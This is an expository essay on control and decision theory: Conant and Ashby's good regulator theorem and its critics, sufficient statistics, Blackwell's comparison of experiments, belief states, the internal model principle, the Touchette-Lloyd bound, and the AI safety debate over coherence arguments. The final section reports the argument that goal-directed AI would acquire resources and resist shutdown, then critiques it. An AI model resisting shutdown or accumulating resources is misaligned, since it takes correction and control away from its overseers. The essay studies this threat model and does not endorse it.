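The paper's claims become weaker between its title and its proof. The title covers every good regulator. In the abstract, Conant and Ashby restrict the claim to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", and say that these must be isomorphic with the system, which usually means a one-to-one correspondence. The theorem shows only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state, and such a function can assign the same action to many states, or even to all of them.

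After the proof, Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, but add that all such regulators are unnecessarily complex. This concession contradicts the title, unless "good" includes being free of unnecessary randomness. In the discussion they return to the strong claim, writing that there can no longer be any question "whether the brain models its environment: it must", although they have just limited the claim to regulators that meet the paper's conditions.

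The theorem applies to the brain only if the brain is the simplest optimal regulator, and natural selection might not make it so. An animal whose behaviour includes harmless randomness does exactly as well as one whose behaviour doesn't. Selection would favour the less random animal only if randomness also had a disadvantage, such as using more energy, and the theorem includes no such disadvantage.

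### What later readers objected to

The mathematician John Baez tried to read the paper in 2016 and got stuck. A comment on Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes Baez's complaint that Conant and Ashby used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not clearly state their hypotheses or conclusion. Baez instead worked out a version of what he guessed the theorem was meant to be.

Wentworth (2021) wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". One of his objections is that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information. Conant and Ashby's diagram shows a regulator that receives information about the disturbance, but their proof lets it choose a separate set of probabilities for each state of the system, which it can do only if it knows the state.

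Without this knowledge, the conclusion can fail. In the exclusive-or case, suppose the regulator observes the coin through a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. It can do no better than copy the reading (or always reverse it), which leaves Z with an entropy of 0.47 bits. If it copies the reading, then when the coin shows 0 it chooses 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, so its action is not a function of the coin. The proof's method of shifting probability no longer works, because the regulator can't detect which readings are wrong.

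In Conant and Ashby's diagram, the system's state is a function of the disturbance, so a regulator that sees the whole disturbance can work out the state. Wentworth thinks they probably intended something like this. The assumption is still very restrictive for a theorem about brains, which usually have to act on partial and noisy evidence.

Wentworth also objects to the theorem's notion of a model, under which a regulator that receives the state of a complicated system and repeats it as output counts as a model of that system. He argues that the theorem shows at most that a noise-free optimal regulator is *equivalent* to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it. The regulator need not reconstruct anything internally.

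Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, say the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimizes entropy must have a deterministic policy. They don't regard such a policy as meaningful evidence of a model, since it could assign the same action to every state. Even determinism follows only if the policy is also required to be simple, because a golfer who picks a random angle on the sloping ground also minimizes entropy.

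Virgo, Biehl and colleagues write in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that Conant and Ashby's paper "doesn't strictly succeed, even in its own terms", because it establishes its conclusion for only some good regulators. They also distinguish between being a model and having one. Conant and Ashby's regulator is supposed to *be* a model, in that it behaves like a simplified version of the system. In the sense Virgo and colleagues prefer, an agent *has* a model if an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that it updates as evidence comes in. They argue that any theorem of this kind must account for both a doorstop, which does its job without sensing or remembering anything, and a detective who eliminates suspects one by one.

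People who cite the theorem often have the detective in mind. Thobani's examples include a 2013 paper in which Martin Seligman and colleagues cite it as proof that the brain must build and use a model of its environment. By "model" they mean a representation that can simulate possible futures, which is far more than a function from states to actions. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem has anything to do with consciousness, but accepts that regulation requires an internal model and gives a thermostat as an example of a regulator that has one. The thermostat responds to temperature, but Conant and Ashby did not prove anything about what it contains.

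### In defence of Conant and Ashby

Conant and Ashby were open about the weakness of their definition. They devoted much of the paper to the difficulty of defining a model. Their examples started with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral and included a relief map of Switzerland, which may exaggerate the heights, and a subway map, which may get only the connections right. They found no natural boundary between models and other things, and mathematical definitions of isomorphism were just as varied. They even acknowledged that an author might seem able to prove almost anything, including the claim in their own title, by choosing suitable definitions.

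The definition they chose is close to one that was already in use for black boxes, which are systems that an observer knows only by their inputs and outputs. If two boxes give equal outputs for equal inputs, one is a perfect model of the other in this sense, whatever is inside them. Conant and Ashby allow the outputs to correspond through a function instead of being equal. If the system and the regulator both respond to the same disturbance i, with responses σ(i) and ρ(i), the condition is

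ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every i.

The theorem implies that if two disturbances put the system in the same state, the regulator must respond to both in the same way. It therefore ignores any difference between disturbances that doesn't affect the system's state. An air traffic controller, for example, would respond in the same way to snow and fog if they had the same effect on the aircraft.

The theorem supports a stronger conclusion if we add the assumption behind requisite variety, that the same action in two different states always leads to different outcomes. If perfect regulation is possible under that assumption, the regulator must take a different action in every state, because repeating an action in two states would produce two different outcomes. The function h is then one-to-one, as in the exclusive-or case, and the abstract's word "isomorphic" is fair, at least for the correspondence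 between states and actions. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a later attempt at a theorem of this kind, describes h as a mapping "that preserves task-relevant structure", which fits such cases well. When Z equals R, h preserves nothing, because no feature of the coin is relevant to the task.

Even a regulator whose actions match the system's states one-to-one may have no memory. It can respond to the current state without being able to predict the next one or to keep acting correctly when it can't observe the system.

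## Results on what a controller needs to know, 1951–2004

Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator observes the system perfectly. Statisticians and control theorists had been working on the more common case, in which a decision-maker sees only part of the situation and has to decide how much of the evidence to keep.

### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is any quantity that one can calculate from data. In 1922 the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything the data say about an unknown quantity θ. Formally, T is sufficient for θ if

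P(data given T and θ) = P(data given T).

Once an observer knows T, the remaining details of the data have the same probabilities whatever θ is, so they don't help the observer learn θ.

Suppose a trader wants to estimate the chance of rain and assumes the weather on different days is independent. Ten days have 1,024 possible weather records. If seven were rainy, all 120 ways of arranging them are equally probable, whatever the chance of rain. The number of rainy days is therefore sufficient, and it has only 11 possible values. If each day's weather may depend on the day before, the order matters and the count is no longer sufficient.

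The trader could also keep a separate count for each half of the ten days, which gives 36 possible pairs of counts. The pair is also sufficient, but it records more than necessary. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic. Two data sets x and y give a minimal sufficient statistic the same value exactly when the ratio P(x given θ)/P(y given θ) is the same for every θ. Of the two statistics here, only the total count is minimal.

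A particular decision may require even less information than a minimal sufficient statistic contains. If the trader will make one even-money bet on tomorrow's weather and had no initial leaning either way, the trader only needs to know whether most days were rainy.

In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) credits Blackwell with showing in 1947 that it is rational to summarize data by sufficient statistics. For example, a trader who recorded only that seven of ten days were rainy can arrange seven rainy and three dry days in random order. The shuffled record has the same probabilities as the original, so any rule for acting on the original works just as well on the shuffled one.

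### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The same kind of imitation can be used to compare two sources of information. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defined an experiment as a set of probability distributions over observations, one for each possible state of the world. A medical test with three results is an example. The numbers here are from QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*.

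| | Positive | Unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient ill | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Patient healthy | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A second laboratory runs the same test but decides each unclear result by coin toss, so it reports only "positive" or "negative". Its reports are right 75% of the time.

By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is at least as useful as another in every decision problem, whatever the prior and the losses, if and only if the second can be produced from the first by adding noise that follows the same rule in every state.

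One half of the theorem is easy, because doctors with the three-way test can toss the coin themselves and then do whatever clients of the second laboratory would do. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the other half with a geometric argument similar to the proof of Wald's theorem. Each way of acting on the first experiment gives every action some probability in every state, and these sets of probabilities again form a convex region. If noise cannot turn the first experiment into the second, then the second experiment, with its results treated as actions, is a point outside the region. A plane separates that point from the region, and its slopes give a prior and losses for which the second experiment is strictly better.

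Adding noise to the second laboratory's reports cannot reproduce the results of the three-way test. If half of all patients are ill, a positive result on the three-way test raises the probability of illness to about 86%, but a positive report from the second laboratory raises it only to 75%. The second laboratory's reports are useless for deciding whether to give a treatment so harsh that it is worthwhile only when the probability of illness is above 80%.

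In 1951 Blackwell proved the harder half only for two possible states and wrote that the general case was unknown. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with settling it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and removed that restriction.

The theorem gives only a partial order, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, so it leaves some pairs of experiments unranked. Suppose test A detects half of all ill patients and never gives a false alarm, while test B detects every ill patient but also flags half of the healthy ones. Only a positive result on A proves illness and only a negative result on B proves health, so adding noise to either test cannot reproduce the other. If half of the patients are ill, and the doctor assigns a loss of 10 to a missed illness and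 5 to a needless treatment, the expected loss is 2.5 with A and 1.25 with B. If the losses are swapped, A becomes the better test, with an expected loss of 1.25 against 2.5 for B.

A process that selects for success on a single task may therefore favour either test, or one that needs little computation and discards most of the information. Only a varied set of tasks pushes an agent to keep all the information, and later proofs that capable agents need predictive memory rely on similar variety.

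### Belief states

A controller usually faces a situation that changes while it gathers evidence. In a partially observed decision problem, the controller receives only noisy observations of a hidden state, which changes from step to step, partly in response to the controller's actions. Suppose a sound machine has a 10% chance of developing a fault each night. Every morning a manager inspects one item it has made and decides whether to stop the machine for a repair, which always succeeds. The item has a 50% chance of being defective if the machine is faulty and a 10% chance if it is sound.

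The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief b′ in each state s′ is proportional to

P(o given s′) · Σ P(s′ given s, a) · b(s).

The sum carries the old belief forward by one step, and the first factor corrects it by Bayes' rule. On the first morning after a repair, the probability of a fault is 0.1 before the inspection. A defective item raises it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09) = 0.36. If the manager carries on, another night raises it to 0.42, and a good item the next morning lowers it to 0.29.

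In 1965 the control theorist Karl Johan Åström showed that an optimal controller needs nothing else from the past. Under any plan, the probabilities of everything that can still happen depend on the history only through the current belief, so two histories that lead to the same belief have the same best plan. The controller can therefore treat its belief as a state that it observes perfectly. The best achievable total of future rewards, V, satisfies

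V(b) = max over a of [r(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o given b, a) · V(b′)],

where r is the expected immediate reward and γ discounts later rewards.

Edward Sondik's 1971 doctoral thesis gave a way to solve such problems when the number of steps is fixed. With two hidden states, V is then the upper edge of finitely many straight lines, each belonging to one plan. The possible beliefs therefore divide into finitely many intervals, with one best plan in each.

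Åström showed that the belief state is enough for optimal control, but not that it is necessary. Suppose the costs make it optimal for the manager to stop the machine whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 30%. After a repair, a run of good items never takes the probability above 14%, and any defective item takes it to at least 36%. The manager can therefore make the same decisions by stopping after every defective item, without calculating probabilities or remembering earlier items.

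With a threshold of 40%, a defective item would justify stopping on any morning except the first after a repair. The manager would then only have to remember whether the last repair was the day before. A process that rewards good decisions would reward this manager as much as one who calculates the belief state every morning, unless the costs or the fault rate change.

### The internal model principle

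In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle for linear systems. It applies to a controller that must keep the whole loop stable and bring an error to zero despite persistent disturbances, such as a constant push or a wave of known frequency. The disturbances come from a source that runs on its own and has known dynamics. The controller must still bring the error to zero if the properties of the plant (the thing under control) differ slightly from those in the design. Francis and Wonham proved that such a controller must respond to the error and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances.

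Take a room that a cold draught cools by a constant d degrees and a heater warms by u degrees, so that it is e = d − u degrees too cold. Let d be 6. A proportional controller, which sets the heating in proportion to the error, might use u = 2e. The room then settles at 2 degrees too cold, because the heating would switch off if the error disappeared. An integral controller instead adds half of the current error to the heating at each step:

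u(t + 1) = u(t) + e(t)/2.

The error falls from 6 to 3, then 1.5, and so on towards zero, while the heating approaches 6. At zero error the rule reduces to the internal model, u(t + 1) = u(t), which a constant draught also follows.

A heater fixed at 6 would cancel the same draught without any model, but it would fail against any other draught. It would also fail if it were worn and delivered only 80% of its setting, which would leave the room 1.2 degrees too cold. The integral controller would remove this error by raising the setting to 7.5. If the draught grew by one degree at every step, the room would settle at 2 degrees too cold, because the integral controller models only constant disturbances. It would need a second integrator to remove that error.

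The necessary model is very small. The controller contains a quantity that stays constant when nothing is wrong, but no description of the window, the weather or the room.

Wonham and others later developed more abstract versions that do not require linearity. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate the version due to Hepburn and Wonham with four assumptions:

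- The environment runs on its own, and the controller observes the state of the plant.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller's state changes without any input from the plant.
- Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

They define a model as a function μ that maps a system's states onto the controller's states and respects the dynamics of both. Letting the system take a step and then applying μ gives the same result as applying μ and then letting the controller take a step. Under the first three assumptions, the controller on target is a model of the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. The fourth assumption makes it a model of the environment.

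The integral controller illustrates the third assumption, since it holds its level once the error is zero. Baltieri and colleagues consider this assumption strong. If the room has random gusts and the target is a range of temperatures, the controller has to keep reacting to stay within it. They also find the fourth assumption hard to motivate in practice.

Like Conant and Ashby's definition, theirs admits trivial models. If a room's walls are so thick that it never needs heating, a heater that is always off counts as a model of the weather. The linear theorem's robustness requirement makes such cases much harder to construct, because a slightly different room would let in some of the cold.

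Baltieri and colleagues also show that whenever a controller has an internal model in their sense, an observer can interpret its state as a belief about which states of the modelled system are possible, and this belief changes consistently with Bayesian reasoning. The reasoning is very limited, because the belief moves forward with time and no observation ever revises it. Virgo and colleagues add that the result requires a controller that can fully observe the plant, which limits its use for agents with bodies and partial senses.

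### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

The internal model principle does not measure how much information a controller uses. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), give such a measure for a single step of control, extending a result they had published in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* in 2000. A system starts in state X, the controller takes action A, and the system ends in state Y. A blind controller chooses its action independently of X. For any controller, blind or not,

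H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A).

The left side is the reduction in entropy. I(X; A) is the mutual information between the state and the action, and B is the largest reduction a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. The inequality closely resembles Ashby's law of requisite variety, with information in place of the variety of actions and B in place of buffering.

To prove it, consider only the cases in which the controller takes one particular action a. Within those cases it behaves like a blind controller that always takes a, starting from the distribution of X given a. It therefore cannot reduce the entropy by more than B, and averaging over the actions gives

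H(Y given A) ≥ H(X given A) − B.

H(Y) is at least H(Y given A), because knowing the action can't increase uncertainty on average. So H(Y) ≥ H(X given A) − B, and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem.

The coin from the exclusive-or example meets the bound exactly. The controller can only leave the coin alone or flip it, and neither action lowers the entropy by itself, so B is zero. With the sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the action and the state share 0.53 bits of information, and the entropy falls by the same amount.

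Other controllers waste information. Touchette and Lloyd analyse one that measures a normally distributed quantity and subtracts the reading from it, to bring it close to zero. If the quantity has variance 3 and the sensor's noise has variance 1, the reading carries 1 bit of information about the quantity, but subtracting it lowers the quantity's entropy by only 0.79 bits. Subtracting three-quarters of the reading lowers the entropy by the full bit. That fraction of the reading is also the Bayesian estimate of the quantity, but an engineer could find the setting by trial and error and build a controller that stores no probabilities.

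*Proof Explained*, part of a December 2025 exposition of the theorem on LessWrong, uses a guessing game. A computer draws a five-bit string at random and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A good strategy is to copy any visible bits and guess 1 for the rest.

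| Bits seen | Output entropy | Entropy reduction | Least information that the bound implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The bound implies so little because B is 1 bit in this game, even though a blind player facing a random string removes only 0.06 bits. If the computer drew only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a blind player who always guessed 11111 would turn both into 00000 and remove 1 bit. No blind player can remove more, whatever the starting distribution.

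An observer can learn more by changing the starting distribution. If the computer draws only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four bits always guesses right and removes 4 bits of entropy. The bound then implies at least 3 bits of information, much closer to the true figure of 4.

*Proof Explained* shows that the theorem is false if a player is compared with the best blind player in the same situation, although that comparison would be more natural. In a modified game, a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000, and the computer chooses between only two strings. A player who sees which one it chose has one bit of information and reduces the output entropy to zero. The best blind player is wrong half the time and leaves an output entropy of 3.48 bits, so one bit of information has made a difference of 3.48 bits.

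The maximum in B makes the theorem true, but it can also make its bound trivial. If one available action resets the system to a fixed state, a blind controller can remove all the entropy from any starting distribution. The theorem then doesn't imply that a controller has any information about the system, even if the controller never uses the reset and relies on its sensors instead. Information also doesn't guarantee success, since a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each will always guess wrong.

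Within these limits, the theorem improves on Conant and Ashby's because it applies to controllers that are far from optimal, and because a constant action never counts as evidence of a model. An observer who knows B needs to measure only the entropy before and after the action, without looking inside the controller. But the information may come straight from a sensor and disappear as soon as the controller has acted. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar bound holds when a controller has to remember earlier states, or when it has to know how the environment works as well as what state it is in.

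## The dispute over coherence arguments for AI, 2018–2025

The control theorems take the controller's aim as given. Researchers in AI safety have used the theorems about preference to ask whether advanced AI systems will have consistent aims at all. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known case that they will. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his writing has shaped much of the debate on LessWrong.

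### From dominated choices to expected utility

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer people and spends $900,000 more than if he had done the reverse. Unless a single price per life fits all his decisions, he could save more people by moving money between options in this way, apart from complications with options too large for the remaining budget. Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, any price in between fits his choices.

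The same reasoning applies to someone with no overall objective. Alice has eight apples and one orange, and likes having more of either fruit. She swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then gives up one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange, leaving her worse off than if she had never traded.

Yudkowsky extends the pattern to risk with a version of Allais's problem in which someone pays a penny to switch to a riskier gamble, then, after a coin toss, pays another penny to switch back. The example works only on someone who fails to anticipate the second payment. Yudkowsky calls Wald's complete class theorem "the real argument" and admits that he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. In a footnote, he describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

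The argument for AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent whose choices don't fit expected utility maximization makes dominated choices.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will make no dominated choices that humans can detect.
3. Therefore, such an AI will look to humans like an expected utility maximizer.

Yudkowsky hedges the conclusion. He presents it as a default that may have exceptions and may hold only approximately, and he mentions detection because perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. Other writers have added two more steps:

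4. An expected utility maximizer pursues goals, which give it reasons to acquire resources and to resist anyone who tries to shut it down.
5. Therefore, advanced AI will tend to do these things.

### Utility functions over whole histories

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at Berkeley, objected to the inference that an agent that maximizes expected utility must have goals. If utility may depend on the whole history, a robot that only twitches counts as a utility maximizer, by the same construction that makes a rock one. Nobody can exploit the robot, but it doesn't have a goal in any ordinary sense.

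Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that the objection is technically sound but thinks it overlooks that an agent will seem goal-directed if a utility function is a good model of it. The twitching robot's utility function is a poor model because it only lists the twitches, so an observer who has the list gains nothing from the utilities.

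In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace argues that pressure towards consistency makes goal-directed behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. She grants that behaviour which looks like a money pump may be what someone wants. A traveller who pays to fly out and pays again to fly home ends up where they started with less money, and has no complaint. Any behaviour could in principle belong to an expected utility maximizer with unusual enough tastes. But knowing that something maximizes expected utility can still help us predict its behaviour, just as knowing that a coin is fair helps us predict roughly how many heads there will be, even though a fair coin can produce any sequence.

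AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that this pressure applies only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. The twitching robot may have no such preferences. In a selection process, however, what the process rewards matters more than what the creature wants. If a company trains delivery robots and scores them by parcels delivered, a robot that drives in circles will score badly even if it prefers to drive that way. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to pursue outcomes, but it comes from how the company scores them, not from a theorem about preferences.

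### What the toy coherence theorem proves

Wentworth's answer to Shah was to fix in advance what the utility function may depend on. He and David Lorell do this in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which develops an idea from the earlier post *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. In their model, the world changes over a fixed number of steps, each action leads to one definite next state, and only the final state has any value. The best final value that an agent can reach from state S at time t is

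V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where the maximum is over the states S′ that the agent can reach in one step. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a state with the highest V.

Suppose a policy sends an agent to room A rather than room B when the agent enters by the front door, and to room B rather than room A when it enters by the side door. The first choice is optimal only if V(A) ≥ V(B), and the second only if V(B) ≥ V(A), so both are optimal only if the rooms have equal value. If more steps follow, the final states the policy reaches from the two rooms must also have equal value. When equalities of this kind link all the final states, the policy is optimal only if every final state is equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too. One example is a policy of always staying put in a world where the agent could go anywhere.

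Wentworth and Lorell claim that a policy is optimal only for uniform values exactly when its reversals link all the final states. This needs a small correction, because their proof defines a reversal as two opposite choices between the same pair of options, which leaves out cycles. Suppose one starting point offers A or B, another B or C, and a third C or A, and the policy chooses A, B and C respectively. It never faces the same pair twice, so it never reverses a choice, but it is optimal only if V(A) ≥ V(B) ≥ V(C) ≥ V(A), which makes all the values equal. The claim holds if cycles count as inconsistent along with reversals, as the last step of the proof assumes.

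The theorem does not show that an agent loses anything by staying put, since the agent may not care where it ends up or may mainly dislike moving. One commenter objected that the toy theorem assumes utilities over outcomes, whereas coherence theorems usually derive them from preferences. Wentworth replied that he wanted to describe systems that influence things far away in space or time. He argued that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximized a utility function over distant things.

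Another commenter noted that the theorem is trivial if the agent always starts in the same place and different paths never lead to the same state. Every path is then the only way to its endpoint, so it is the best way to reach some possible goal. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct. In the example with two doors, the paths no longer merge if the final state includes a record of which door the agent used. An agent that values "room A by the front door" and "room B by the side door" is then consistent. Shah's utility over histories can therefore be expressed as utility over final states, as long as the final state contains a complete record of the history. Wentworth answered that the agent in the model must observe the entire state, which no real agent can do at the level of microscopic physics.

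The proof also covers nearly optimal policies, since a reversal then implies that two values are close instead of equal. But it fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The theorem therefore derives no probabilities, and its conclusion is about utility, not *expected* utility.

### Committees with a veto

Wentworth had earlier argued that avoiding dominated choices doesn't require a single utility function. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee of two that chooses a pizza and changes its order only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They will exchange a plain pizza for one with either topping, and exchange that for one with both, but they won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse. Since their preferences contain no cycle, nobody can charge them for a series of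 trades that ends with the pizza they started with.

A unanimous committee can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. Each member ranks all the options, and the committee prefers one option to another when every member ranks the first at least as high and some member ranks it higher. The order dimension is the smallest number of rankings needed. It is one when the agent can rank all the options, and two in the pizza example.

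Economists already had a stronger result for lotteries, the multi-utility theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. Wentworth conjectured that a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers could represent a system that acts under uncertainty, and called the question wide open. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, had proved something close to the static part of this conjecture. He removed completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and obtained a convex set of expected utilities in which the utility function may vary with the state. At least one member of the set pairs a probability distribution with a utility function that does not vary with the state.

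Wentworth added the idea of internal state. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. No ranking of cities fits these preferences, but a ranking may exist if "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" count as different states. The traveller can't switch between these two states, so they have no occasion to prefer either one. In a market, the division of wealth is the internal state, and *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives a numerical example.

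Wentworth's committee model gives a reason why preferences might be incomplete and a rule for acting when they are, which is to keep what one has. The multi-utility theorems provide neither, because they describe a ranking without specifying how the agent acts when two options are unranked. But Wentworth's model is also very permissive, because one can always split a state according to how the system reached it, much as Shah lets utility depend on the whole history. The model is informative only when someone can identify the internal state independently, as an economist can by looking at who owns what.

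### Thornley's case against coherence theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the first premise of the coherence argument for AI in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley checked the results that writers on AI safety had cited and found that none shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated choices.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
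|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences fit the expected utility formula if they satisfy certain axioms | They don't involve dominated choices |
| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the laws of probability, or change in the wrong way, expose a bettor to sure loss | They put no constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It involves neither preferences nor dominated choices |
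| Complete class theorem | Undominated rules maximize expected utility for some prior | It assumes a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes |

Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive the expected utility theorem from the assumption that an agent has no vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so assumed that preferences without cycles must rank every pair of options. Gustafsson's money pumps address completeness, but his pumps for the other axioms assume that preferences are complete. If the pump for completeness fails, the other pumps don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

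In Thornley's example, A is a Fabergé egg, A+ is the egg and a dollar, and B is a long-lost wedding album. The owner prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B, and as with the patient's two treatments, this lack of preference isn't indifference.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the pump in 1997. The owner starts with A+ and knows that a dealer will offer B for it, then A for B. Neither swap goes against a preference, so the owner may accept both. They would then have A, the egg without the dollar, although they could have kept A+.

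But the owner's preferences never force this loss, and the owner can prevent it by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. The owner may swap A+ for B, but must then refuse to swap B for A, because A is worse than A+. Refusing doesn't go against their preferences, since they don't prefer A to B.

Thornley also proves that the rule never makes agents act against their preferences, provided those preferences are transitive and the agents know what offers are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose an agent can take X now or wait and choose between Y and Z. It waits only if at least one of these is not worse than X. Suppose the rule then forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must take Z. If Z were worse than Y, it would also be worse than X by transitivity. Both later options would then be worse than X, and the agent would not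 have waited.

The rule requires memory. An owner who gave up A+ for B must refuse A, while one who inherited B may accept it, although both now have the same album and the same offer. Wentworth uses internal states to describe this kind of path dependence. The rule also violates Gustafsson's principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, but selection for wealth would favour it anyway, as with the academic's contracts.

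Thornley adds that if agents don't know what offers are coming, any loss may result from their ignorance rather than a defect in their preferences. This is a fair defence of their rationality, but a selection process penalizes both kinds of loss equally.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*), the philosopher Adam Bales also examined the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if maximizing expected utility. Bales concluded that the argument fails, but that the way it fails helps us understand how to model advanced AI.

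### Contracts that complete the preferences

After an argument from Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, Wentworth withdrew the claim that incomplete preferences need not involve a dominated strategy in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). His committee rule avoids the pump from A+ down to A, but it misses a chance to trade up from A to A+. A committee that holds A will refuse B, even if an offer of A+ for B comes next.

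Wentworth and Lorell propose that the members sign a contract before any offers arrive. One agrees not to block swaps from A to B, and the other agrees not to block swaps from B to A+. To keep the bargain fair, each promise takes effect only with a certain probability, which the members choose so that the committee ends up with B as often as before. The only change is that the committee sometimes ends up with A+ instead of A, which both members prefer.

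Suppose there are 100 such committees, of which 60 start with A and 40 with B. Each committee that holds A can swap it for B once, and each that then holds B can swap it for A+ once. Under the contract, all accept the first swap, and each accepts the second with probability 0.6.

| Policy | End with A | End with B | End with A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Contract (on average) | 0 | 40 | 60 |
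| Plan ahead, with preferences unchanged | 0 | 40 | 60 |

The last row shows a solution other than the contract. A committee that holds A and knows both offers are coming can compare A with A+ directly and accept both swaps. A committee that starts with B can keep it. Selection would eliminate the policy in the first row but would not favor either of the other two.

The case for contracts is stronger when the agents can't look ahead. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for their committee to be short-sighted when it trades but far-sighted when it signs contracts. They reply that this fits situations in which a designer, evolution or a training process shapes the preferences beforehand. Even then, the argument requires some opportunities to be more common than others. If A leads to an improved B as often as B leads to an improved A, a short-sighted agent misses an improvement half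 the time whichever it chooses, so a fixed preference between A and B gains it nothing. The argument also assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely and can settle on a contract. Wentworth and Lorell present it as an intuitive sketch that someone else should make rigorous.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives formal results on the other side. It builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as no cycle of preferences contains a strict one. Under the rule in the 2023 post, an agent first rules out the available plans that its preferences reject. It then avoids any remaining plan that was worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. The post proves that this agent is never forced to accept a sure loss and never accepts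 one voluntarily. The result also holds under uncertainty if the agent uses backward reasoning.

One remaining worry is that such an agent might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which the post calls trammelling. The post compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop, but its choice was still arbitrary. The post also considers agents that don't know what choices lie ahead. No completion occurs unless new options appear, and the number of mutually incomparable ones then limits how much occurs. A commenter objected that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment, when the agent picks its plan.

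A single run can't settle this, because an agent that ends with B and never with A might rank B above A, but separate choices between pairs of options can. An agent with the preferences in Thornley's example always chooses A+ over A, but may choose either option when offered A+ and B, or A and B. No single utility function over the three options fits these choices, because if A+ and A were each tied with B, they would have the same utility.

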